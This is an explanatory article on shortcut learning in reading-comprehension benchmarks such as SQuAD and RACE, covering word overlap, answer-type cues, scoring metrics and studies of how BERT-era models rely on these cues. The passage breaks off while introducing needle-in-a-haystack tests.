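# Shortcut learning in reading-comprehension benchmarks: word overlap, answer-type cues and failures under paraphrase

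## How machine reading comprehension is tested and scored

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given passage. Researchers use it to measure how well a computer system handles written language, and they compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of passages, questions and reference answers. A system can often find the right answer just by matching words between the question and the passage, or by looking for a date when the question begins with "when". Researchers call reliance on such regularities shortcut learning, and it makes a high score hard to interpret.

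An invented example will serve throughout:

> Passage: The Marn bridge was designed by Anna Keller. Work began in 1931. It opened to traffic in 1936.
>
> Question: When did the Marn bridge open to traffic?

A person who answers "1936" has probably worked out that "it" refers to the bridge and that starting work on a bridge is different from opening it.

### Answer formats

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) sorts benchmarks into four formats by the type of answer required. In extractive question answering, the answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage, such as "1936". A multiple-choice version would offer options such as 1931, 1936, 1940 and 1963. A cloze version would blank out a word ("The Marn bridge opened to traffic in ___"), and a free-form version would accept an answer in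 the system's own words.

Much of the research on shortcuts uses an extractive dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to write questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, a paragraph on rainfall comes with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer "gravity". In version 1.1 the paragraph always contains an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer to create version 2.0, in which a system must also abstain when there is no answer. The official test questions are hidden, so teams submit their program and the organisers run it, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explain in *CS224n Competition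 on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*.

RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known multiple-choice benchmark in this research. It contains 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The options need not repeat the passage's wording, and some wrong options use that wording to mislead. In one story, a girl returns a letter to the mailman, telling him she cannot pay the postage. She later explains that her fiancé had put his news in signs on the envelope. Asked why she returned the letter, a pupil who relies on what she told the mailman will choose "she had no money to pay the postage", but the correct answer is "she had already known what was written in the letter".

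### Exact match and F1

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Random guessing on RACE scores about 25%. Spans are harder to mark because two people can agree on an answer and still highlight different words. SQuAD therefore uses two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match gives a prediction 1 if it is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats prediction and reference as unordered bags of words and combines two fractions: precision *P*, the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference, and recall *R*, the share of the reference words that the prediction contains. The formula is

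F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and a system predicts "movement of the monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues give this pair as a typical mismatch between annotators. Without "the", the prediction has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision *P* = 2/4. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall *R* = 2/2. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. Each test question has several reference answers. The scoring program takes the highest F1 against any of them, averages over all questions, and multiplies by 100.

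F1 weights every word equally. If the reference answer were "in 1936", the wrong answer "in 1931" would still score 0.5 because the word "in" matches.

On SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, under both exact match and F1. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9 out of 100. That is a better baseline than zero for judging scores on version 2.0.

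Lai and colleagues mention two further measures for longer answers, BLEU and ROUGE, which also count overlap between the prediction and the reference. All of these scores compare the system's output with an answer key and do not measure how the system arrived at that output.

### Three generations of model

The systems in this literature fall roughly into three generations, which differ in how much text they learned from before being applied to the benchmark.

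Around 2016 the usual approach was to design a neural network for the task and train it on one dataset. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) describes BiDAF, a small network of about 2.6 million adjustable parameters that studies of shortcuts often test. BiDAF turns each word of the passage and question into a vector (a list of numbers), based partly on its spelling and partly on a ready-made table of word vectors, the only component that comes from text outside the training dataset. It then adjusts each vector to reflect the neighbouring words. The central step computes a similarity score between every passage word and every question word, and uses these scores to mark the parts of the passage relevant to the question. Finally, BiDAF gives each passage word one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being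 the last, and returns the span with the highest product of the two.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, split training into two stages. During pre-training, the network processes about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia with a fraction of the word pieces masked, and learns to predict the masked pieces from the text on both sides. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the benchmark's questions. For SQuAD, fine-tuning adds only two vectors, one for scoring each word as the start of the answer and one for scoring it as the end. Such models are called pre-trained encoders, which turn text into vectors and do not write text. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters.

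Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) built RoBERTa by training BERT's architecture for longer on about ten times as much text. To answer a RACE question, RoBERTa scores each of the four options separately, together with the passage and question, and picks the one with the highest score.

General language models, such as those of the GPT and Claude families, need no fine-tuning on the benchmark. The user puts the passage, the question and an instruction into a prompt, and the model writes an answer. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) still lists RACE among the benchmarks for such models. Exact match and F1 can give low scores to their correct answers. If a model answers the Marn question with "It opened to traffic in 1936", it is correct, but against the reference "1936" its exact match is 0 and its F1 is 0.29. An evaluator therefore has to ask for the bare span or mark the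 answers in some other way. The model may also have seen benchmark text before, since SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia and may well be in its training text.

The table compares the fine-tuned and single-dataset models with human scores, using figures from Seo et al., Devlin et al., Liu et al., Rajpurkar et al. and Lai et al. SQuAD cells give exact match, then F1. All figures are for single models on the test set, except RoBERTa's on SQuAD 1.1, which are for the development set. BERT was trained on another question set, TriviaQA, before SQuAD 1.1.

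| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 68.0 / 77.3 | 59.2 / 62.1 (variant that can abstain) | – |
| BERT (large) | 85.1 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.1 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa | 88.9 / 94.6 | 86.8 / 89.8 | 83.2 |
| Human | 82.3 / 91.2 | 86.9 / 89.5 | 73.3 (crowdworkers) |

### Passing the human score

In January 2018, models from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reports scores of 82.44 for Alibaba's model, 82.650 for Microsoft's and 82.304 for humans. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, dates the company's result to 11 January and claims it was the first to beat the human score, although Microsoft had submitted its model some days earlier. By December, models had also passed the human F1 score of 91.2. The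 nlnet system scored 91.7 on the leaderboard, and Devlin and colleagues reported 93.2 for an ensemble of BERT models.

Models took a little longer to match human scores on SQuAD 2.0. When the dataset was released in June 2018, the best model its creators tested scored 23.2 F1 points below humans. By July 2019, RoBERTa was 0.3 points above humans on F1 and 0.1 below on exact match. On RACE, RoBERTa beat the crowdworkers by about ten points but remained well short of the 94.5% that Lai and colleagues call the human ceiling. That figure is the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer key, rather than a measured human score.

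The human scores on SQuAD are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Rajpurkar and colleagues first calculated a human score by treating one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the other answers as references, which gave an exact match of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8 on the test set of version 1.0. Most of the mismatches were over inessential words, as with the monsoon trough. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduces a rival benchmark of questions on news articles, reports a human F1 on SQuAD of only 80.7, measured by a different method. The figure of 91.2 is probably too low, as its makers pointed out in 2018, because it rests on one person's answers; for version 2.0 they took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Training may also help a model avoid mismatches over inessential words. A model trained on SQuAD's 87,599 training questions can learn where annotators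 tend to begin and end an answer, while a crowdworker new to the job has not had that practice, and this could account for some of the machines' lead in exact match.

Even with a generous allowance for this, systems score at or near the human level. Rajpurkar and colleagues, who built SQuAD, nevertheless wrote in 2018 that the systems that had passed the human exact-match score were "still far from true language understanding", although a reader of the Fortune headline would conclude that they understand what they read. Jia and Liang, two of those colleagues, had raised the same doubt a year earlier, when the best system was still at 84.7 F1. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they observed that a model can do well on average by picking up superficial cues if those cues point to the right answer in most of the test questions. A person who scores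 91 on a comprehension test has almost certainly read the passages, since people have few other ways to reach that score. A network trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same source may have other ways, and the score alone cannot rule them out.

### A mechanical reader

Such a way need not be complicated. Jia and Liang cite an argument by Weissenborn and colleagues that simple rules for matching answer types and keywords are enough for many SQuAD questions. The following rule, the *mechanical reader*, is an illustration of the idea:

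A word-overlap heuristic considers only the sentences that contain a phrase of the requested type. It selects the one that shares the most content words with the question and answers with that phrase. If sentences tie, it selects the earlier one.

Content words are words that carry the subject matter, unlike "the", "did" and "to". Different forms of a word, such as "open" and "opened", count as the same word.

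The answer to a "when" question should be a date. The first sentence of the Marn passage shares "Marn" and "bridge" with the question but contains no date, so the mechanical reader rules it out. "Work began in 1931" has a date but shares no content words with the question. "It opened to traffic in 1936" has a date and shares two, "open" and "traffic". The mechanical reader therefore answers 1936 and scores full marks on exact match and F1. It never establishes what "it" refers to, or that a bridge opens after work on it has begun.

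Real passages are harder than the Marn passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested one baseline on SQuAD that counts the words and word pairs a sentence shares with the question and ignores the type of answer. It reached an F1 of only about 20. Their better system, a statistical model that weighs many hand-built features, including shared words and the grammatical category of the candidate answer, scored 51.0. It chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was finding the right words within the sentence. The mechanical reader doesn't face that difficulty in the Marn passage, because neither of its dated sentences contains more than one date.

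## What counts as a shortcut

The mechanical reader answers the Marn question correctly without doing what the question was meant to test, and most researchers would say that it takes a shortcut. Some use the word for the rule a model follows, and others use it for the pattern in the data that lets the rule succeed. They also disagree about whether a shortcut has to fail somewhere.

### Two definitions

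Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule (a relationship between input and output that a model implements) that passes an ordinary benchmark test but fails an out-of-distribution test. An ordinary benchmark only tests a model on new examples from the same source as its training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that have changed in a systematic way. Of the rules that fit the training examples, only some pass the first test, and only a few of those pass the second.

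One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

Ho and colleagues define a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model score highly without acquiring all the intended knowledge. Their definition does not include poor performance on changed data, which they consider the most important side-effect of learning shortcuts.

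If no model has picked up a correlation, Ho and colleagues would still call it a shortcut, but Geirhos and colleagues would call it only a "shortcut opportunity". A rule that bypasses the intended knowledge but never fails on any changed test is also a shortcut only under Ho and colleagues' definition. Both definitions depend on what the benchmark's makers intended, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition.

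For reading comprehension, we can combine the two definitions and call a shortcut a rule that gives right answers on a benchmark by using a regularity in its data, without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. A shortcut question is one that a shortcut can answer correctly, whether or not a given model uses that shortcut.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Criticism of a benchmark score can involve three claims:

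1. The dataset contains shortcut questions.
2. The model uses the shortcut.
3. The model lacks the intended skill.

The Marn question supports the first claim, since the mechanical reader answers it correctly. If BERT also answers 1936, that leaves open how BERT got there. One way to find out is to edit the passage so that the rule and a proper reading lead to different dates:

> The Marn bridge was designed by Anna Keller. Its approach road opened to traffic in 1931. The bridge itself followed in 1936.

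The second sentence now shares "opened" and "traffic" with the question, while the third shares only "bridge", so the mechanical reader answers 1931. A model that still answers 1936 is not following that rule here.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models rely on shortcuts in natural language inference, a task related to reading comprehension. The model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored 70%, so the dataset clearly contains shortcut questions. Srikanth and Rudinger then took 300 examples that simple hypothesis-only models got right and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would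 give the same answer as before and be wrong. The RoBERTa model given both sentences scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment.

So a dataset can contain a shortcut that a model trained on it largely does not use. It is less clear how far this holds for other tasks. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. A model trained without the passage can use only the question, so its score is weak evidence of what a model with the passage does. Ho and colleagues are therefore too quick to take high scores from question-only models as a sign that models "abuse shortcuts".

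The second claim doesn't imply the third either, because a model can use a shortcut on some questions and something better on others. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied three shortcuts on SQuAD 1.1: answering from the first sentence, answering from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only phrase of the right type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts solve, then tested them on other mixtures of questions. Both models did better where any one of the shortcuts worked than where none did, which suggests that they had learned a combination of the three. But RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions that none of the shortcuts solves, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that it can learn more sophisticated solutions even from training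 data that the shortcuts fully solve. Some of RoBERTa's advantage may come from a fourth, unidentified shortcut.

A low score on a test for a shortcut can also be misleading. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a large RoBERTa model on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words although the first does not entail the second. The model scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a dataset built to detect reliance on shared words, but 93.6% on similar pairs from the dataset it was trained on. Many HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in the training dataset, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". The model may therefore have failed because it had not learned these constructions, rather than because it always relies on shared words.

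### Artefacts, memory, knowledge and strategy

An annotation artefact is a pattern that gets into a dataset through the way people made it. In SNLI, for example, the words "cat" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022, *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, citing earlier work). Negation words are also associated with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. A shortcut is a rule that may exploit an artefact or a pattern that no annotator introduced. Geirhos and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise cows partly by the grass around them, a pattern that also exists outside the dataset.

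Memorising test items is also different from using a shortcut. A model that saw a test question and its answer during training can repeat the answer, but this does not help it with new questions from the same source. A shortcut does help with those, so testing the model on new questions by the same writers would expose memorisation but not a shortcut. Ho and colleagues, however, count overlap between training and test sets as a type of shortcut.

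Background knowledge can produce an answer without the passage, as when someone who knows a little physics answers "gravity" to SQuAD's question about what causes precipitation to fall. This knowledge is true outside the benchmark, so it is not a regularity of the benchmark's data, but a right answer based on it is equally poor evidence of reading as one based on such a regularity. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard default answers from background knowledge as part of understanding language. Asked in 2022 who the president of the United States is, a system should have answered Joe Biden if given no context, but Josiah Bartlet if the context was the first season of *The West Wing*. A system that answers Biden in the second case is using background knowledge where it should use the text.

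Reasonable reading strategies are the hardest to separate from shortcuts, because they use the same cues. Joshi and colleagues offer two probabilities that help:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label changes if someone replaces the cue with something else that fits the sentence.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with a different label acquires this one if someone inserts the cue.

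A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and a good model should ignore it. Shared words score high on necessity but low on sufficiency. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor", so even an ideal reader has to notice which words match. Looking for shared words is therefore sensible, but it becomes a shortcut when the reader treats the match as enough to establish entailment.

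### Three hard cases

Shinoda and colleagues classify a question as solvable by type matching if its answer is a named entity and the passage contains no other entity of that type. An example is a "when" question whose answer is the only date in the passage. In SQuAD 1.1, choosing that date is a valid inference because the passage always contains the answer. A sensible exam candidate would use this rule, but could do so without knowing what happened on that date. This is therefore a shortcut question, and a correct answer, from a person or a system, is evidence neither for nor against comprehension. The rule becomes unreliable when the passage may not contain the answer. If the original Marn passage stopped after "Work began in 1931", the rule would still give 1931, but the correct response in SQuAD 2.0 would be to abstain.

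A person who skims a page for a keyword and finds the answer next to it has used much the same rule as the mechanical reader. They have taken a shortcut on that question, but nobody concludes that they cannot read. Most people who skim can read properly when the keyword doesn't lead to the answer, and there is usually plenty of other evidence that they can read. The second claim holds here without the third. For a model, the tester has to gather that other evidence by asking questions on which skimming fails. Whether answering them correctly would amount to comprehension is a separate question.

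The definitions differ most on cues that hold in nearly all real text as well as in the benchmark. For example, the answer to a "who" question is almost always a person or a group, because that is what the word means. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which comes from a different branch of machine learning, formally defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the proper feature provides during training, but adds none once the predictor is in use. A cue that remains informative in use is not spurious in this sense, but it can still be a shortcut under the definition of Ho and colleagues if it lets the model do without the intended knowledge.

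Whether a cue such as word overlap counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is for. Relying on the cue is fine if the only goal is right answers on ordinary text, but testing whether a model reads requires passages where the cue points to several candidates or to the wrong one, even if such passages are rare elsewhere.

### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word in a language understanding task should, by itself, carry any information about the right answer. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In a four-option test, for example, an option that contains any given word should be correct a quarter of the time. They reason that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually expresses praise in film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic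 sentence, and does not judge a review by that word alone.

To find words that break the condition, they use a standard statistic:

z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p* is the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. Suppose a word occurs in 400 options of four-option questions, and 140 of those options are correct. Then *p* = 140/400 = 0.35 and *p*₀ = 0.25. The denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 0.0217, so z = 0.10/0.0217, or about 4.6. This means that the number of correct options is about 4.6 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance.

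This would be overwhelming evidence for a single word chosen in advance, but a researcher who checks a whole vocabulary will find some high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues checked 28,000 words in SNLI and divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, so a word needed a z of about 5 to count as significant. The word in the example would just miss that threshold.

A high z also does not mean a strong cue. If a word occurs in 40,000 options and 27% of them are correct, z is about 9.2, twice the value in the example, but picking options with that word barely beats guessing. Gardner and colleagues intended the test to catch such slight but reliable deviations, and in SNLI they found them even for words like "for" and "to". They then gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. Words with a high z for a label raised the model's average probability for that label by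 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-z words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in a sentence.

Collecting more data from the same source does not weaken a word's correlation with a label. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who associates a word with one label. When the word comes up with a different label, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and tries again. With two labels, the word then occurs with the favoured label in 1/(2 − *r*) of cases. For *r* = 0.2 this is about 56%, however large the dataset, but the z-statistic grows with the square root of the number of occurrences *n*, from about 1.1 at *n* = 100 to 11 at *n* = 10,000.

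Shinoda and colleagues applied the statistic to the answer options in RACE. The highest values were 23.6 for "and" and 20.7 for both "above" and "may". RACE is therefore far from being a competency problem. The test cannot be applied directly to SQuAD, because its answers are spans rather than labels from a fixed set.

### Do single words carry information anyway?

The main objection to counting every word that predicts the label as a shortcut is that words in real language predict labels even when nobody has biased the data. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a toy grammar for sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". No word predicts the sentiment only if pizza and sushi are praised equally often, negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences, and exactly half of all sentences contain a negation. Real text doesn't meet these conditions,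 and a larger grammar adds more. Testing whether single words predict the label also misses some words that affect it. In perfectly balanced data, "not" would predict nothing on its own, yet adding it to a sentence would still reverse the sentiment.

Schwartz and Stanovsky add that balancing single words across labels does not remove shortcuts. Suppose a training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If pairs are balanced too, the same problem arises with longer combinations, and once every combination is balanced, the model has nothing left to learn.

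Gardner and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews, and call it a red herring only for testing linguistic competence. They also concede in a footnote that some near-perfect correlations are facts of grammar, not artefacts. Their answer is a good defence of balanced test sets, which need not resemble ordinary text. It is a weaker defence of the claim that all single-word correlations are spurious, and it does not address the point about longer combinations.

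Eisenstein proposes concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them should not change the right answer. Finding them takes knowledge of the task. In RACE, for example, "may" and "above" both have a z of 20.7. "May" probably scores highly because cautious statements are more often true than flat ones. Changing "may" to "will" can make a true option false, so a good reader has to notice it. "Above" probably comes from options such as "all of the above", which examiners seem to like as a correct answer. Rewording that option as "every one of these" would remove the cue and leave the answer correct.

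## Word overlap between question and passage

Word overlap consists of the words that a question or an answer option shares with some part of the passage. It depends on two texts, unlike the cue "above" in RACE, where an option containing that word is likely to be correct whatever the passage is about. Each overlapping word may appear equally often in right and wrong answers, so the z-statistic would not detect the cue, and researchers have to measure overlap directly.

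### Counting shared words

The mechanical reader counts shared content words. Jia and Liang use the longest run of consecutive words that two texts share to help explain which questions a model still answers after they add a misleading sentence. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, measure overlap by dividing the number of question words that occur in the passage by the total number of words in the question. They include words like "the" and "in", since even these can help to locate an answer.

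The table shows all three measures for the sentences of the Marn passage. The question, "When did the Marn bridge open to traffic?", has eight words, and "open" and "opened" count as the same word.

| Sentence | Shared content words | Longest shared run | Share of the question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Marn bridge was designed by Anna Keller. | 2 (Marn, bridge) | 3 (the Marn bridge) | 3/8 |
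| Work began in 1931. | 0 | 0 | 0/8 |
| It opened to traffic in 1936. | 2 (opened, traffic) | 3 (opened to traffic) | 3/8 |

The first and third sentences tie on every measure. If only identical forms count, "opened" in the third sentence is no longer a match, and the first sentence scores higher although it contains no date. Word overlap alone is therefore not enough to answer the Marn question.

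The overlap also depends on which words are counted. The passage as a whole contains six of the question's eight words, or 75%. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, ignore function words and proper names in their reading-comprehension test. Under that rule, only "bridge", "open" and "traffic" remain, and the overlap rises to 100%. Overlap percentages from different papers are rarely comparable.

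For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is the share of an option's words that occur in the passage. *MCScript* (2018) is a benchmark that mixes questions about a text with questions that need common sense. One of its baselines picks the option with the highest literal overlap and breaks ties at random. If the Marn question offered 1931, 1936, 1940 and 1963, this baseline would eliminate the last two and be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing.

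### How the questions came to share words with the passage

SQuAD's crowdworkers could see each paragraph while they wrote questions on it, and they had about four minutes to write up to five. This made copying tempting, so Rajpurkar and colleagues asked for questions in the workers' own words, repeated the request beside every paragraph and disabled copy and paste.

This only partly helped. One paragraph contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and the question on it is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The writer replaced "thronged" with "went" and kept the next six words. Names and technical terms are hard to replace, and the quickest way to write a question is to remove something from a sentence.

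Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand according to how they differed from the sentence containing the answer. In 33.3%, the main difference in wording was a synonym, and in 9.1%, connecting the words required world knowledge. A question could have several labels, so at least 57% had neither. The most common label, at 64.1%, was a difference in sentence structure, which doesn't affect a program that only counts words.

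Word matching works less well on examination questions. Lai and colleagues tested a method that slides a window along the passage and picks the option whose words match best. On RACE, it beat random guessing by 28.6% in relative terms, or about 32% correct with four options. On three cloze benchmarks, it beat guessing by between 50% and 92%. Teachers and examiners wrote RACE's questions to catch out pupils who match words, whereas crowdworkers paid by the hour have no such aim.

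### The hand analysis of CNN/Daily Mail

Some of the earliest evidence on how well word matching can answer questions comes from a cloze benchmark that predates SQuAD. Researchers at DeepMind built it from news articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, which come with bullet-point summaries. They removed one name from a bullet point, and the system had to supply it from the article. They also replaced all the names with numbered markers so that a system couldn't answer from general knowledge.

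Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, sampled 100 CNN questions and assigned each to the first category that fitted. They then counted the correct answers from their own two systems, a classifier with eight hand-designed types of feature and a small neural network.

| Category | Questions | Classifier correct | Network correct |
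|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the words around the blank also surround a name in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase: exactly one sentence says the same thing in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue: only some words or ideas match | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error: the software that inserted the markers confused who was who | 8 | 4 | 3 |
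| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Only two questions in the sample required the reader to combine sentences. Chen and colleagues concluded that the task mostly required finding the single most relevant sentence, and that the systems were already close to the highest achievable score because a quarter of the questions were faulty or too hard for people.

Exact matches made up just 13 questions in the table, too few to show that literal overlap solves the benchmark. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 7% to 21%. Matching words were still the classifier's most useful evidence. When Chen and colleagues removed the feature that compares the one or two words on either side of the blank with those around each name, accuracy on the development set fell from 67.1% to 60.5%, the largest drop for any feature. The network did better mainly on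 the paraphrases, where it had learned that different words can mean similar things. This is a real improvement in handling language, although the task is still to match the question to a sentence.

### From word counts to FastQA

The simple overlap baseline had a low F1 on SQuAD, about 20, but random guessing scored only about 4. When Rajpurkar and colleagues removed the features for shared words from their stronger statistical model, F1 fell by three points, to 48.1. That drop understates the value of shared words because other features also used them, such as the grammatical path from a shared word to the candidate answer.

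Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, measured the value of overlap in a neural network. They started from the rule that an answer should be of the right type and have many question words near it. They then built a network, FastQA, that gets very little else to work with. For every passage word it receives two extra numbers, the word-in-question features:

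- The binary feature is 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 if it does not.
- The weighted feature also gives credit to related words and favours question words that are rare in the passage. If only identical words count, it equals the number of times the word occurs in the question divided by the number of times it occurs in the passage.

In the Marn passage, "bridge" occurs once in each text and gets a weight of 1. If the passage mentioned the bridge five times, the weight would be 0.2, because the word would no longer help much in finding the right place.

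Without these features, the network scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. Adding the binary feature alone raised this to 71.8, and adding both raised it to 74.9. After Weissenborn and colleagues added vectors based on spelling and a more thorough search for the best span, FastQA scored 77.1 on the official test set. BiDAF, which compares every passage word with every question word, scored 77.3, and r-net, the best single system on the leaderboard at the end of 2016, scored 77.9. An extended FastQA with its own comparison step reached 78.9. The more complex methods for relating question to passage, which most researchers were then working on, added less than two points.

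The gain of almost 14 points from one binary digit per word does not prove that SQuAD is a word-matching exercise. Weissenborn and colleagues give another explanation. The network without the features processes the whole passage before it has any information about the question, so it has to retain whatever any question might require. Marking the question's words lets it retain what is relevant, which would also help a system that understood the passage.

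Their inspection of individual answers provides more direct evidence. The type-and-proximity rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers (88%), but this alone shows only that the shortcut works on most of those questions. The errors are stronger evidence about how the model answers, because the rule predicts particular wrong answers, and 35 of 55 errors (64%) matched its predictions. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", which is next to "Buddhism" in the passage. The correct answer was Taoism.

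Weissenborn and colleagues believe that FastQA, and probably its rivals, mostly learned to pick candidate answers that match the expected type and appear near words from the question. In their own experiments, a simpler network that scored candidates only on these two cues, with no proper model of word order, reached 56.2 F1. FastQA scored about 20 points higher, so it had learned to use the cues much more selectively or had learned something beyond them.

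### Questions that share few words

If a model relies on word overlap, it should do worse on questions with little of it. Shinoda and colleagues tested this in 2021 with BERT on SQuAD 1.1. They called a question hard if the passage contained at most 30% of the question's words. Judging from their scores, only about 5% of the development questions and 7% of the test questions qualified. However, a question can easily have high overlap because a long paragraph contains most of the common function words.

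One of the hard questions is "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" The passage says that the iPod, besides being a respected entertainment device, "has also been accepted as a business device". The smaller BERT model answered "entertainment". To answer correctly, a reader has to see that "aside from" means "besides" and that "recreational" corresponds to "entertainment".

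| F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | Low overlap | Higher overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base), development | 81.1 | 88.4 | 7.3 |
| BERT (base), test | 82.0 | 84.8 | 2.8 |
| BERT (large), development | 87.7 | 93.2 | 5.5 |
| BERT (large), test | 87.8 | 89.9 | 2.0 |

The difference is clear on the development questions but small on the test questions, where chance could explain much of it. Low-overlap questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, because they can require knowing a synonym. BERT still scores 82 or 88 on them, far above what word counting could achieve, so it benefits from overlap but does not depend on it.

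Training data can strengthen the overlap cue. Researchers had built programs that generate extra training questions from passages, and Shinoda and colleagues found that the four they examined all produced questions with more overlap than SQuAD's own. This is probably because developers tuned the programs to score well on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human-written questions, and copying from the passage is a safe way to raise that score. Adding about a million of these questions to the training data could raise scores on high-overlap questions and lower them on the rest. With one generator, SemanticQG, the smaller BERT model gained about one point of exact match on high-overlap development questions and lost almost two on the others.

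The harm was less consistent than this example suggests. The smaller model's scores on the hard questions fell in four of eight comparisons (four generators, two sets of questions) and rose in the other four. Shinoda and colleagues had more success with 70,000 questions in which they replaced words shared with the passage with synonyms from a dictionary, turning "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" into "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?" These questions raised the smaller model's exact match on the hard test questions from 70.9 to 73.6 and left its overall score almost unchanged. The larger model gained only half a point on the hard questions and lost 1.4 points on the higher-overlap ones.

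### Long documents without literal matches

A SQuAD paragraph is short enough for a model to consider every sentence. Word overlap is much more useful in a document of many thousands of words, where it helps the model locate the relevant passage. Developers commonly test language models by hiding one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asking about it. If the question repeats the needle's words, the model can find it with little more than a keyword search.

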